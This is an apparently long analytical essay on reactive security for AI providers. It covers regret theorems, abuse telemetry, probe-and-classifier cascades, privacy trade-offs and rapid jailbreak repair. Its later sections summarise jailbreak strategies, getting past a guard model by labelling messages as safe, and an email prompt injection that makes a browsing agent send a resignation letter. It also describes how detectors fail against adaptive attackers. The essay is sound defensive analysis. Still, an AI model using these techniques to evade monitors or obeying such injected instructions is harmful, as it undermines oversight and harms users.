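Barth and colleagues use a star-shaped graph to show the value of reacting. In this graph, a starting point leads directly to several targets that look alike. Suppose there are ten targets, each with an attack surface of 1, and the defender has a budget of 10. One target holds a prize worth 5 to the attacker, and the others hold nothing.

A planner who doesn't know where the prize is can do no better than spend 1 on each target. The attacker then pays 1 for a prize worth 5, a return of 5. A planner who knows where the prize is spends all 10 on that target, so the attacker pays 10 for the same prize, a return of 0.5. The attacker's return is ten times higher against the uninformed planner, whatever the prize is worth.

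The reactive defender doesn't know where the prize is either. An attacker who goes straight for it gets it once at no cost. The defender then knows about only the edge to the prize and spends the whole budget there, so every later attack costs the attacker 10.

A cleverer attacker would first attack each of the ten targets once, at no cost, to make the defender spread the budget evenly. The next attack on the prize would then cost only 1. But the prize would have 15 per cent of the budget after that attack, 58 per cent after six attacks and 99 per cent after twenty.

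| Defence | Attacker who always goes for the prize | Attacker who tries every target once, then goes for the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 on each target | 5.00 | 4.55 |
| Fixed, all 10 on the prize | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reactive | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The theorem also covers any other sequence of attacks, including those designed to confuse the defender. With these numbers, the attacker's average profit per attack exceeds the average under the best fixed defence by at most about 1.4 after 100 attacks and at most about 0.11 after 10,000. The clever attacker in the table reaches about half the theorem's limit for 100 attacks.

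The permitted total still grows, from about 140 after 100 attacks to about 1,100 after 10,000. The average falls only because the number of attacks grows faster than the total.

No reactive defender can avoid this growth. Barth and colleagues imagine an attacker who tosses a coin each round to choose between two edges. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, so a reactive defender has, on average, half the budget on the edge that is attacked. However, in 10,000 tosses the more common side comes up about 5,040 times on average, and the best fixed defence has its whole budget on that side. The expected gap between the two defences grows with the square root of the number of tosses, as does the theorem's permitted total.

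A second theorem concerns the attacker's return on attack. Given enough rounds, the ratio of the return against the reactive defence to the return against any fixed defence falls below any chosen number above 1. For the ten targets, the theorem's formula requires about 78,000 attacks to guarantee a ratio of no more than 2. The formula overestimates the number needed, though. The profit theorem implies the same guarantee after about 600 attacks, and in the table the ratio is already below 1.1 after 100.

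### As good as the best fixed defence

A reactive defence can match the best fixed defence and still fail to prevent harm. If the prize were worth 1,000 instead of 5, the informed planner would still make the attacker pay only 10, leaving a profit of 990 per attack. A reactive defender who held the attacker to an average profit of 990.1 would satisfy the theorem, but the company would lose heavily under both defences.

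A fixed defence is also a weak standard of comparison when attackers change targets. Suppose there are two targets, each with a prize, and attackers hit the first 10,000 times before moving to the second. The reactive defender's rule gives old attacks as much weight as new ones, so almost all the budget is on the first target when the attackers move. For the first 9,000 attacks on the second target, less than 1 per cent of the budget protects it. The theorem still holds, because over the 20,000 rounds no fixed defence could have made the attackers pay more in total than the informed planner's 10 for every two attacks.

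As a partial answer, Barth and colleagues report that their results stay qualitatively the same against a planner who can redivide the budget a fixed number of times, provided the defender uses a different method from online learning. They also advise security chiefs to consider all past attacks but give older ones exponentially less weight, which their own rule doesn't do. Against adversaries who adapt, that advice seems more useful than the rule.

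The reactive defender can also beat a planner who is wrong about what attackers want. Barth and colleagues give an example in which the defender has a budget of 9 and two targets, worth 1 and 10 to the attacker. A planner who thinks attackers care about profit spends all 9 on the larger target, which leaves attackers a profit of 1 from either target. If attackers care about return on attack instead, this plan fails badly, because attacking the smaller target costs nothing and the return is infinite. The reactive defender uses the same rule whether attackers care about profit or return on attack.

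Real attackers may also overlook opportunities. A software company might find five equally serious flaws in its product while attackers know about only one. A planner would divide the repair work equally among the five, whereas a reactive defender would concentrate on the one attackers are using. The reactive approach saves money as long as nobody discovers the other four.

### What fails without each condition

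The result from Barth and colleagues holds only if the defender can move its defenses easily, survive attacks, and observe them. Barth and colleagues name the first two as conditions and build the third into their game.

If the defender can't see the attacks, an attacker can use the same edge forever at no cost, because the defender never learns to spend money protecting it. Seeing only part of what happens can also increase the defender's losses. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), which gives spam filtering as an application, completed a classification of games in which the learner doesn't observe its losses directly. The games are classified by how fast the learner's regret grows, where regret is how much worse the learner does in total than the best fixed choice. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) gives the corresponding growth rates for a related family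 of games.

In trivial games the regret is zero. In easy games it grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for Barth and colleagues' defender. In hard games, where the learner sometimes has to make a choice already known to be bad to get information, it grows as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. In hopeless games, the feedback can't distinguish between choices that matter, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, regret is 100 in an easy game, about 460 in a hard one and 10,000 in a hopeless one. A spam filter that gets no feedback on which delivered messages were spam is in a hopeless game, and more experience won't improve it.

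*Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management*, a simulation study, examines organisations that pay for incident response only once incidents become frequent, severe or costly enough. It finds that the problem with this approach is partly the delay and partly a self-reinforcing loop that keeps managers unaware of the risks. Presumably, a company that can barely investigate incidents finds few of them and so sees little reason to spend more.

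The second condition is that the defender can easily move defences. Suppose the defender of the ten targets builds walls that cannot come down. The attacker first hits an empty target, and the defender spends the whole budget walling it in, which leaves the prize undefended from then on. In Barth and colleagues' game, the defender has to take budget from other edges to strengthen one.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) analyses a learner that incurs a fixed penalty every time it changes its choice. If the learner sees the loss every option would have produced, regret still grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If it sees only the loss from the option it chose, regret grows as the two-thirds power, because the learner has to keep switching to find out which option is best and incurs the penalty each time. A switching penalty therefore harms a defender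 more when it sees less. Barth and colleagues' defender sees the attacker's whole path, so a small penalty would probably not overturn their result.

In practice, withdrawing a defence may be harder than adding one. Katz and Livshits (2016), in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, observe that attackers often abandon a method for a more lucrative one, but defenders rarely retire the protection against it because they often can't prove that it is no longer needed. As old protections accumulate, so do their false alarms and the costs of running and maintaining them, which leaves the defender with less and less budget to move. The defender also has to move that budget quickly. In the game, the new division of the budget takes effect before the next attack, whereas real defenders face an exposure window, the time from an attack's first success to when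 a fix is in place everywhere.

The third condition is that no single attack is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues exclude catastrophic attacks because the defender would have no later round in which to use what it had learned. In their game, the first attack along any edge is undefended, so if an edge led to the company's ruin, the first attack along it could end the game.

Even a defender who learns quickly could not rely on a falling average risk. Suppose the first attack has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attacks, reaching 0.01 per cent by the 10,000th. The average chance of catastrophe per attack approaches zero, like the average excess profit in the theorem. But the defender has to survive every attack, so the chances of survival multiply, and the chance of surviving all 10,000 is only about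 14 per cent.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learners who face this problem and can consult a mentor who knows how to act. They assume that an action safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They prove that, in general, a learner who asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The exception is when the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. Then the rate of asking and the total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own can both fall to zero.

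The mentor's knowledge must come from something other than past disasters, so the learner is no longer purely reactive. The assumption about similar situations is also hard to satisfy when an adversary chooses the situations, because requests worded as similarly as the two about a stolen card can need opposite answers. Plaut and colleagues allow any measure of similarity, including one based on meaning, but the assumption has to hold under at least one measure.

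### When it pays to wait

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) argues that it can be rational for a company to leave known weaknesses open when it doesn't know which one attackers will use. Companies often do this, and observers tend to call it negligent.

Böhme and Moore compare a company that has one chance to buy defences with one that can buy more after seeing which attacks occur. In their model, each company faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a defence against each one. It knows what the defences cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest attack that the company hasn't blocked, and goes ahead only if it is profitable.

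| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Further chances: defences bought in advance | Further chances: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, waiting has no value because the company already knows which attacks to block. At uncertainty level 1, a company that can wait buys fewer defences in advance and suffers more attacks, but its return on security spending is 52.8 per cent instead of 31.2 per cent because it spends less on defences it didn't need. At level 4, a company with only one chance to buy defences buys nothing, while one that can buy more later has a reason to start.

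These figures come from invented values, and the result relies on the same conditions as Barth and colleagues' theorem. An attack reveals the weakness it used, and the company can respond in the next round. A successful attack costs $25,000 against an asset worth $1 million, so the company can afford to learn from attacks. Böhme and Moore also find that when uncertainty is moderate and defences have large up-front costs, it is worth buying more of them in advance.

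Böhme and Moore count only the company's own losses. If a stolen database harms customers more than the company, waiting may be rational for the company but bad for everyone else. They accept that public policy may have to make up for the underinvestment.

### Is reacting just chasing bugs?

Barth and colleagues agree with Ranum and Schneier that chasing one bug after another is probably a poor strategy, but they argue that a defender can react without doing that. If an attack exploits a flaw in a web application, a bug-chaser fixes that flaw, while a strategic defender would consider the whole record of attacks and might hire a consultancy to look for every flaw of that type in the application.

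The difference matters most against an attacker who studies the defender. Suppose a bug-chaser guarding the ten targets always moves its entire budget to the last one attacked, and the attacker alternates between the prize and an empty target. The budget is always on the other target, so the attacker pays nothing and takes the prize every second round. Barth and colleagues' defender would soon have about half its budget on each of those two targets, and the attacker would pay about 10 for every prize, the same as under the informed planner.

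A defender who remembers a few more attacks can still be exploited. *Morshed* (2020), a study of how people invest in security, describes an attacker who knows that the defender considers only the most recent N attacks and chooses the path that appears least often among them. Even a defender who remembers every attack can be exploited. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence of attacks that makes a defender who relies only on past frequencies choose badly again and again, so that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This can happen when the defender always adopts whatever would have worked best so far, because a small change in the record can flip the whole defence. The multiplicative rule avoids this by moving the budget gradually.

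This is a good answer to Ranum's complaint about fixing bugs one at a time, but it only partly answers Schneier. In Barth and colleagues' game, the planner and the reactive defender divide the same budget over the same graph, and neither can remove an edge or reduce its attack surface. Schneier wants engineers to design systems with fewer holes, which would change the graph. A structural defence such as CaMeL changes it by stopping text on a web page from adding steps to an agent's plan. The theorem covers how well a defender can do with the edges that remain, but not how much to spend on removing edges.

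## Telemetry: how attacks are noticed

The reactive defender in Barth and colleagues' game learns about each attack as soon as it ends. An AI provider has to look for attacks in its telemetry, the records of how people use its models. Nearly all of those records come from people who want help with code, homework or emails.

### What providers keep

Many businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company logs this traffic by default to monitor for abuse. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs can include prompts, responses and the results of any classifiers that checked them.

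When a consumer's chat appears to break Anthropic's rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. An investigator could therefore learn that a classifier flagged an account five years ago, but not what the person had written.

### Cheap checks first

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. Their employer, Google DeepMind, therefore uses probes to look for cyber misuse of its Gemini models. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. To train one, researchers run harmful and harmless examples through the model and find weights for those numbers that give the harmful examples higher scores.

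A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so the only added computation is the probe's own arithmetic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a simple probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use a probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and a classifier that needs more compute checks only those that score above a threshold. In December 2025, they ran the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent. The cascade used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run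 the team's earlier classifier on every exchange.

The classifier reads each response together with the request that produced it, because attackers had learned to make either one look harmless alone. Some scattered the pieces of a question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". Reading both together cut the rate at which red teams found serious vulnerabilities from about 19 per million attempts to 9. With the probe added, red teams found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

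Google DeepMind's cascade dismisses prompts that a probe scores very low, flags those it scores very high, and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that such a cascade could make fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash checking every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. A new probe design that looks for the highest-scoring passage helped, but none of the team's techniques did much to stop attackers who adapted to the probe.

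### A million false alarms

Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the malicious conversations (its recall) and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It catches 950 malicious conversations and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

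Suppose a second detector, with 90 per cent recall and the same false-alarm rate, checks everything the first one flags. If the two make their errors independently, the second also flags 855 of the 950 malicious conversations and about 1,000 of the million harmless ones. Reviewing these at two minutes per conversation would take less than two working weeks of staff time.

But the detectors may make the same mistakes. Over the billion conversations, the second detector would raise about a million false alarms of its own. The table shows what happens if the first detector also wrongly flagged some of the same conversations.

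| Checks before human review | Malicious conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 950 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 33,000 |
| Both, with independent errors | 855 | 1,000 | 46% | 62 |
| Both, sharing a tenth of their false alarms | 855 | 100,000 | 0.8% | 3,400 |
| Both, sharing all their false alarms | 855 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 33,000 |

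If the provider tested the second detector on ordinary traffic, it would measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent no matter how large the overlap was. To find the overlap, it has to test the second detector on conversations that the first one flags.

Shared errors on malicious conversations do less damage in this arrangement. A conversation gets through if either detector misses it, so the pair would catch 900 if the second detector missed every conversation the first missed, and 850 if they never missed the same one. However, all these figures assume that attackers behave as they did when the provider measured recall. Someone who finds a wording that the first detector misses can use it repeatedly, and those conversations will never reach the second detector.

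Combining a probe with an ordinary classifier may reduce the overlap, because the probe works on the model's internal activity and the classifier on the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier agreed less than the scores of two classifiers, and that pairing a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show how often both would raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations.

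Some abuse is much more common than one conversation in a million. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy. At that rate, about one in thirteen of the first detector's flags would be correct.

False alarms are also easier to tolerate when software acts on them without involving staff. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 0.05 per cent, a billion requests would produce 500,000 refusals. Many users could reword their requests or give up, but no provider could investigate 500,000 people.

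### Linking conversations and accounts

Counting flags by account would remove most false alarms if they occurred at random. Suppose the billion conversations come from ten million accounts with 100 conversations each, and 100 of those accounts have ten malicious conversations each. If staff use only the first detector and review only accounts with at least five flags, they will find practically all the malicious accounts and, on average, fewer than one innocent account.

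In practice, false alarms tend to come from the same innocent people, such as a network engineer who asks about network security every day. Attackers can also spread their work across more accounts. If each of the 1,000 malicious conversations came from a different account, the five-flag rule would almost certainly catch none of them.

Providers therefore look for similarities between accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and groups the descriptions whose lists are close together. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

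On 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion conversations would cost about $490,000.

Clio revealed a group of many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together, and removed them. In several such groups, the wording varied enough to evade a simple search for matching text.

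Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit material. A second classifier trained on similar examples could easily make the same mistakes.

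Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. Its groups can also include innocent people, and Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically based on a group alone.

### When people investigate

Flags are only one source of leads. Anthropic's investigators also use information from partners and public sources.

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which can cause severe pain and fever for months, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the application said the research would take place at a military institute.

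The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It routed its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of conversations. Its developers had also arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days.

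Few cases can receive this much attention. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, so software presumably made most of the decisions.

### What the records miss

A harmful project can consist entirely of conversations that look harmless. Anthropic describes a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on a network of dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, the fake people exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep talking. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary roleplay app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

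Attackers can also split an operation between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, unless the providers share what they know.

A provider also needs to learn which of its verdicts were right. Card issuers often find out weeks later, when a cardholder disputes a payment. AI providers may never find out, because someone whose jailbreak worked has no reason to report it. Banned users can appeal, and Anthropic upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received in the first half of 2026. But most banned users didn't appeal, and missed attacks produce no appeals.

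When Tamkin and colleagues looked for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers, they used another model's ratings as the correct answers. They had good reason to trust those ratings in general, but this method can't find mistakes that the model and the classifiers share. A provider that relied on it alone would be much like the spam filter that gets no data on which delivered messages were spam.

Even an expert who reads the whole conversation may be unable to tell what the user intends. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could have produced either painkillers or poisons. It concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that providers also need to know who the user is and which institution they work for.

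Developers get even less telemetry from open-weight models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the published weights without sending the developer any data. Developers can't ban these users or update a filter on their machines. Companies that host the model for others can keep logs, but attackers don't have to use a hosted version.

Copying can create a similar problem for models whose weights are secret. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. Anthropic could detect the copying because it happened on Anthropic's service. However, Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way, and Anthropic has no records of what people later do with it. If attackers move to such models, Anthropic will record fewer attacks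 even if the total hasn't fallen.

### Privacy

Many businesses that handle medical, legal or financial information have arranged zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or responses after processing them. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, including for customers who previously had zero data retention.

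Some customers objected that this conflicted with their legal duties or their promises to clients. A more general objection is that a company shouldn't keep and search the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. The base-rate calculation supports this objection, because even with two independent detectors, more than half of the conversations that reached a human reader would be harmless.

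Anthropic responded first by restricting access to the conversations it retains. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can read some, such as those its systems flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. The company deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data.

Staff can also work from summaries instead of conversations. Clio's models leave out personal details, and the software discards groups that come from too few accounts. A model then checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information. An audit covering 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee privacy mathematically, and that private details could get through if several protections failed together. *CLIOPATRA* (2026)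 examines attacks on Clio that aim to extract private information from its summaries.

These protections are much weaker when Anthropic investigates misuse. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic has to do this to ban anyone, so using summaries addresses the privacy objection mainly for research into how people use Claude.

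Both companies have since proposed leaving the data with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that searches for patterns across a customer's conversations and tells OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Software still has to read the conversations, but OpenAI's staff can't. The system is for businesses, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that it doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

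Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which flags go to the customer's own staff for review. Until the system was ready, Anthropic agreed to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the affected models, without data retention. Sending flags to the customer should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly for a customer like the platform in the chikungunya case, whose own developers were helping users get around the safeguards.

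## From a detected attack to a working fix, and how fast

After an attack is detected, engineers still have to build a fix, check that it works without blocking too many ordinary users, and deploy it everywhere the model runs. People can keep using the attack until then, so the exposure window is the sum of the times to detect, build, test and deploy.

The expected harm from a new attack is roughly

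uses per day × harm per use × exposure window in days

Suppose people use a new jailbreak against the card-fraud filter 40 times a day, and each use costs a victim £50 on average. The company takes 12 hours to notice, 3 to build a fix, 12 to test it and 9 to deploy it. The jailbreak therefore works for 36 hours, and the expected harm is £3,000. Saving an hour at any stage would prevent about £83 of that harm.

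### Uses that nobody notices

The half day in this example comes from assuming that the company has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each use, so on average it first notices the jailbreak at the 20th use. The actual number varies widely by chance. Ten uses pass unnoticed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and about one jailbreak in twenty would be used 58 times without anyone noticing.

The company notices a jailbreak after an average of 20 uses, whether those take an hour or a year. If someone uses the jailbreak once every five days, the company takes about three months to notice, and the day it spends on the fix adds almost no harm. If a popular website posts the jailbreak and people use it 5,000 times a day, the company notices within minutes, and nearly all the harm happens while it works on the fix. Better detection therefore helps most when an attack is rarely used, and a faster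 fix helps most when it is popular.

The calculation assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to notice. If the company notices 10 per cent of the uses of one jailbreak and none of the uses of another that is equally common, the average is still 5 per cent, but the second jailbreak stays open indefinitely.

Use also tends to grow as people copy one another. If a jailbreak gets ten uses on its first day and twice as many each day after that, it gets 310 uses in five days and 10,230 in ten. Halving the window from ten days to five would prevent 97 per cent of the uses. But if most of the use comes in the first few hours, as in many phishing campaigns, a fix that takes two days may prevent little of it.

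### Building a fix from one example

If the company blocked only the exact wording it found, attackers would soon reword it. Peng and colleagues proposed blocking the whole class of attack instead, and built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to test this. For each of six attack strategies, the defender sees some successful jailbreaks and updates the defence once. The researchers then test the updated defence on new attacks of the same kind and on a variant the defender hasn't seen.

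| Strategy | What the defender sees | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the prompt until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | The request is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt tells the model to answer everything, with a warning if necessary | The prompt also tells it to begin by agreeing |
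| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Contains more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves gradually towards a forbidden topic | Each message is in code |
| Cipher | The request is in a Caesar cipher or number code | The request is in Morse code |

The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a separate model that screens prompts. The guard easily stopped ordinary many-shot attacks. The researchers got past it by adding a note to each message saying it was safe, which worked because the guard is a language model and tends to follow instructions.

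All five response methods begin by generating many variants of each example jailbreak. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes a similar one that asks for something else harmful. The researchers generated 1,000 variants for each strategy, though some were useless. For example, when the model had to adapt a Skeleton Key jailbreak to bomb-making, it wrote a request for a household device to warn the neighbours of an emergency.

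| Response method | How it works | Result after one example of each strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the guard on jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Attack success fell more than 240-fold on the same attacks and more than 15-fold on unseen variants |
| Regex | A model writes text patterns that match the jailbreaks but not known harmless prompts | More than 15-fold on the same attacks, but much less effective on variants |
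| Embedding | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them | Lost much of its effect on variants |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guard the five known jailbreaks most like the new prompt | Lost less of its effect on variants than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt, worded to counter the jailbreak | Sometimes worked better on variants than on the same attacks |

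Much of the success of guard fine-tuning, the best method, came from the generated variants. Across old and new kinds of attack, the attacker's success rate was about 12 per cent without variants and about 1.3 per cent with 1,000 per strategy. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through by the sixth try without variants and by the 53rd with them. That is a large difference when combined with account bans, though a patient attacker could still get through. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped guard fine-tuning somewhat and the other methods very little.

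This kind of fix should be quick to build. Training the 8-billion-parameter guard for one pass over about 12,000 prompts probably takes a few hours at most on suitable hardware, so a provider that took a week would spend most of that time on other steps.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, but Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable, and guard fine-tuning caused only a very small one. They measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after filtering out inappropriate content. The filtering probably removed many of the harmless requests that look most like attacks, such as a novelist's questions about poison. The harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that guard fine-tuning may have done well partly because the guard adjusted to that collection.

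The benchmark skips the detection stage by giving the defender successful jailbreaks to learn from. In practice, Peng and colleagues hope that bug bounties will help, and that most people who find jailbreaks will be well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. They also hope that attackers will try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. Both would warn the provider before much harm was done, but neither is certain.

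The researchers chose the unseen variants in advance, so nobody studied the retrained guard to find a way past it. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on the twelve published defences suggest that someone who did would succeed far more often than 1.3 per cent of the time. The benchmark also tests only one update, whereas a real provider would have to keep responding for years.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two studies that each tested nine defences, one against 19 attacks and the other against nine. Both concluded that no defence was best overall. The paper's own procedure first discards defences that make the model much less useful. It then tests the rest, alone and in combination, for how well they stop attacks, how useful they leave the model and how much memory they need. A provider could run a procedure like this in advance, so that its engineers don't have to choose a method during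 an attack.

### How people repaired their defences

The best evidence on repeated attack and repair comes from Tensor Trust, a game in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to talk their way into other players' accounts. Each player could read every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

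Of the 12,531 break-ins studied, only 27 per cent were followed by any activity in the game from the account's owner within a week. When owners did return, 32 per cent of the break-ins led to a changed defence within an hour, 62 per cent within a day and 78 per cent within a week. Across all break-ins, only 21 per cent led to a changed defence within a week. Most of the unrepaired accounts belonged to people who weren't there to look at the log.

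Owners also reused the attacks, though less often than they repaired their defences. Among break-ins after which the owner returned, the owner used the same attack or a close variant on someone else within an hour in 15 per cent of cases, and within a day in 37 per cent. Attackers had received 23 per cent of the texts behind successful break-ins from other players before first using them. Players reused attacks partly because the game rewarded attacking and showed everyone the full text, whereas a provider can keep its logs private.

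The repairs helped, but the same attacks often still worked. In the pooled data, the exact text that had broken a defence succeeded 86 per cent of the time before the change and 36 per cent after it. Chen and colleagues also compared each repaired account with other accounts facing the same attacks over the same period. The success rate fell by 47 percentage points more on the repaired accounts when they counted only the identical text, by 38 points more for close copies, and by 25 and then 17 as they included looser ones. Each estimate is based on between 126 and 203 break-ins and has a wide margin of error, but fixes also worked less well on variants in RapidResponseBench.

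A provider's engineers should do better than hobbyists rewriting a prompt, because they have more data and can retrain the guard. But the hobbyists had one advantage, since they could tell for certain from the game which attacks had worked.

### Searching for attacks before anyone uses them

A defender who waits for attacks to appear in the logs can't start on a fix until someone has used the attack. Searching for attacks lets the defender start earlier. If the company finds the card-fraud jailbreak two days before any outsider does, and the fix takes one day, the exposure window for that jailbreak is zero. Finding it after an outsider does can still help, especially if people use it so rarely that it would take months to notice in the logs.

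OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI made the update because its own automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections.

The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when an attack succeeds. It writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker can learn more from each failure than they can.

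OpenAI trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. In one of its attacks, an email in the user's inbox contains hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and resigns on the user's behalf. Some of the attacks take tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can train the attacker even when an attack's success or failure becomes clear only late.

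When the attacker finds a new attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, concentrating on attacks the current agent fails to resist. The December 2025 update gave all Atlas users a retrained agent. The company also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the agent and other safeguards around the model. When it sees outsiders use a new technique, it can have the attacker imitate it and look for variants. OpenAI gave no figures for how long the update took or how much it reduced successful attacks. It said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

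Outsiders have since found ways past such defences. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a more general attacker called GPT-Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) explains that it tries a prompt, reads the response and adjusts the next attempt, dropping attacks that fail and developing those that work. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which GPT-Red learns to attack while other models learn to resist. *SEAS* (2024) had already tried this on a smaller scale, improving an attacking model and its target together over three rounds, after which the target was about as secure as GPT-4.

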